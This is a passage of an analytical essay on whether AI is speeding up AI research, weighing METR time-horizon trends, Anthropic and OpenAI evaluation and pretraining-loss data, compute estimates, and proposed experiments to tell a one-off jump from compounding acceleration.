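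One test measures how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, which is closer to the work that matters for a capability explosion. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2's score is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean that the model can do 62.8% of a researcher's job. It also doesn't show what happens to the tasks the model can't do, which limit how much the research speeds up.

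### Time horizons

The best-known public measure of progress is METR's time horizon. In 2025 Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks that ranged from choosing which file probably holds a password, which takes a few seconds, to software projects of about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in all. They then gave the tasks to 13 models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

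chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its time horizon. The exponent β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80% reliability only on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86.

By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks of about 50 minutes in early 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI reports about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

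If the 2025 curve still has the right shape, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would perform like this:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 90% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 42% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The ends of the curve are much less certain than the middle, but the table still shows why a long time horizon doesn't mean a company can leave a model unsupervised for a day.

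Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the best models would have reached time horizons of six to seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported growth nearly twice as fast, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

This is separate from the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. The time-horizon trend steepened in 2024, and Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October of that year. METR's comparison of Anthropic starts from that faster period, so if both results are right, progress at Anthropic sped up twice.

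Public time horizons don't clearly show the later speed-up. Estimates from early 2026 already put their doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, so the November figure looks like a continuation of the same trend. The lack of a clear speed-up may only mean that Anthropic moved faster than the industry, or that its best models were unreleased. Small changes in this trend are also hard to see. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, which would suggest that progress was still speeding up.

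Another analysis by Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures. The best description was a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. But several other curves also fit each measure well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that a large increase in RL would bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about three hours. The amount of RL grew a lot that year, and progress was perhaps 50% faster than the long-run trend, without any very large jumps. This fits the view that better environments and more RL mostly sustain a fast trend, at least while people do most of the building.

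The longest time horizons are the least certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the old tasks were very long, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. The harder tasks from November should reduce this uncertainty, but they make comparisons with earlier models less direct.

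In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. The November figure of up to 27 hours is only slightly above her forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks. Someone who had sharply raised their forecast because of the 12-hour result alone would probably have expected a higher figure.

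### What the tests leave out

The length METR gives for a task can overstate how long it would take an employee who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If the same were true of the newer tasks, someone who knew the project well could do a 27-hour task in 1.5 to 5.4 hours. METR's tasks, like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, leave out much of what makes an experienced researcher fast.

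Models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, than on tidy tasks of the same length. But Kwa and colleagues found that scores on messy tasks had improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. The gap may therefore not hold back progress for long, though even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

Models have done less well at research that can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is similar to designing a training environment, since both require choosing a task that reveals a real weakness and a way of scoring it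 that a model can't fool. The failure to design useful evaluations is therefore evidence against the direct route, even though models already write much of the code for environments.

In AI research, a model that can carry out a well-defined experiment but can't identify which evaluations are worth having will make researchers faster without replacing them. When METR visited Anthropic, employees similarly described AI mostly helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training.

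### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on anyone choosing tasks. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

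Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the multiple between four and ten, depending on how one fits the lines. Even a multiple of four is a very large change, and under standard scaling laws one would expect the fall to slow down.

gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. That changed around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use the chips it had accumulated in the meantime to train still larger models. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

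If a company were catching up after a long delay, its loss would fall slowly and then quickly, even without help from AI. Anthropic's loss curve offers some support for this explanation. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR found the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies use different text, so the shapes of their curves can be compared but the values can't.

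Techkoll reports that METR found no matching jump in two general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesized that a model's ability depends both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses a large number of output tokens, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two.

In 2024 and 2025, RL taught models to make good use of long reasoning, while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. In 2026, pretraining improved quickly instead. If one source of progress took over as the other slowed, the overall trend could have stayed steady even though each advance looked revolutionary at the time.

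### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan replied to OpenAI that Anthropic's models show the same gap between loss and ability as GPT-4o and o1. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall of 0.156 in a year would correspond to a gain of about 56 points, nearly twice the gain in even Anthropic's accelerated trend. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the ratio, but this gap is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's steep trend line reflects a comparable rise in ability.

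Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to Pachocki's proposal to use it to limit AI development. Loss doesn't capture the gains from RL, and it can change when a company alters the mix of training text or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more RL, which may be riskier.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Performing 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 400 trillion operations a second, and would cost roughly $200 million at $3 per chip-hour.

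This fits METR's finding that faster scaling of compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It also makes an explosion through software easier to imagine, because AI researchers could supply the ideas. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need far more chips to find out how to train its final model than to train it.

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes better data, so a good new set of training environments could count towards it. Epoch AI says estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress could change almost tenfold under different statistical assumptions.

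### Environments or research?

RL comes after pretraining, so repairing a model's weaknesses in environments can't directly lower its pretraining loss. If AI helped to bring about the recent fall, it did so by helping with research on pretraining, for example by filtering text or testing new designs. The loss record therefore says something about the research route and almost nothing about the direct one. (Companies can add records of agents at work to later pretraining text, which would give environments an indirect effect, but how much this matters is unclear.)

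AECI has the opposite problem, because RL raises it directly, as the Sonnet models show. A faster rise could come from better research methods or from more environments covering more of what the benchmarks test. METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because an agent that builds a thousand coding tasks and an agent that finds a better optimiser both count as AI speeding up progress.

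METR may have seen enough data to work out how much of each new model's gain came from pretraining and how much from RL, which would show where the acceleration is coming from. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says Anthropic provided metrics on both stages, along with the training compute used in each. If most of the acceleration came from RL, it would also matter how many of the new environments were built by models, and whether scores rose in subjects those environments didn't cover.

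Until then, the evidence modestly favours the research route. The people METR interviewed talked about trying more ideas. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks better use of compute is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Models that can't yet design a useful evaluation are unlikely to choose their own curriculum well.

### One doubling or a series of them

A pace that has doubled once is very different from a pace that keeps doubling, but the two look alike at first. Suppose the index used to gain 15 points a year and gained 30 in the year to October 2026. Several kinds of growth would fit:

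| | Total gain by October 2026 | By October 2027 | By October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Pace doubles once | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Pace doubles every year | 30 | 90 | 210 |

By October 2027 the gaps between the rows would be 15 and 30 points. The uncertainty range for a single leading model can be about 7 points wide, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's public index, so scores from several models should be enough to tell the rows apart. The tests would have to stay the same, or mostly the same, and still be hard for the best models. With scores for unreleased models, we could tell sooner.

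Ideas get harder to find, so a company needs ever more research effort even to keep progress twice as fast for years. That effort can come from chips, new staff or better AI.

A company's capability scores alone don't show whether an acceleration is self-sustaining or comes from adding compute and staff. Outsiders could tell the difference if they also knew the company's research compute and headcount.

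A controlled experiment would be more direct. Anthropic could give some research teams its latest model and others the model from six months earlier, give every team the same number of chips, and compare how much each reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed result. Repeating this with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing, and how fast. Coding speed wouldn't be a good substitute, because AI can lead people to do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. METR separated speed from value in its 2026 survey of AI use for this reason.

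Some small-scale public data of this kind already exist. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), the public record credited four recent improvements to AI agents by April 2026. Such improvements can matter for much larger models. For example, Muon, an optimiser from the speedrun, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But the agents' training data may have included some of the ideas, so an apparent discovery could be one that a person had already published.
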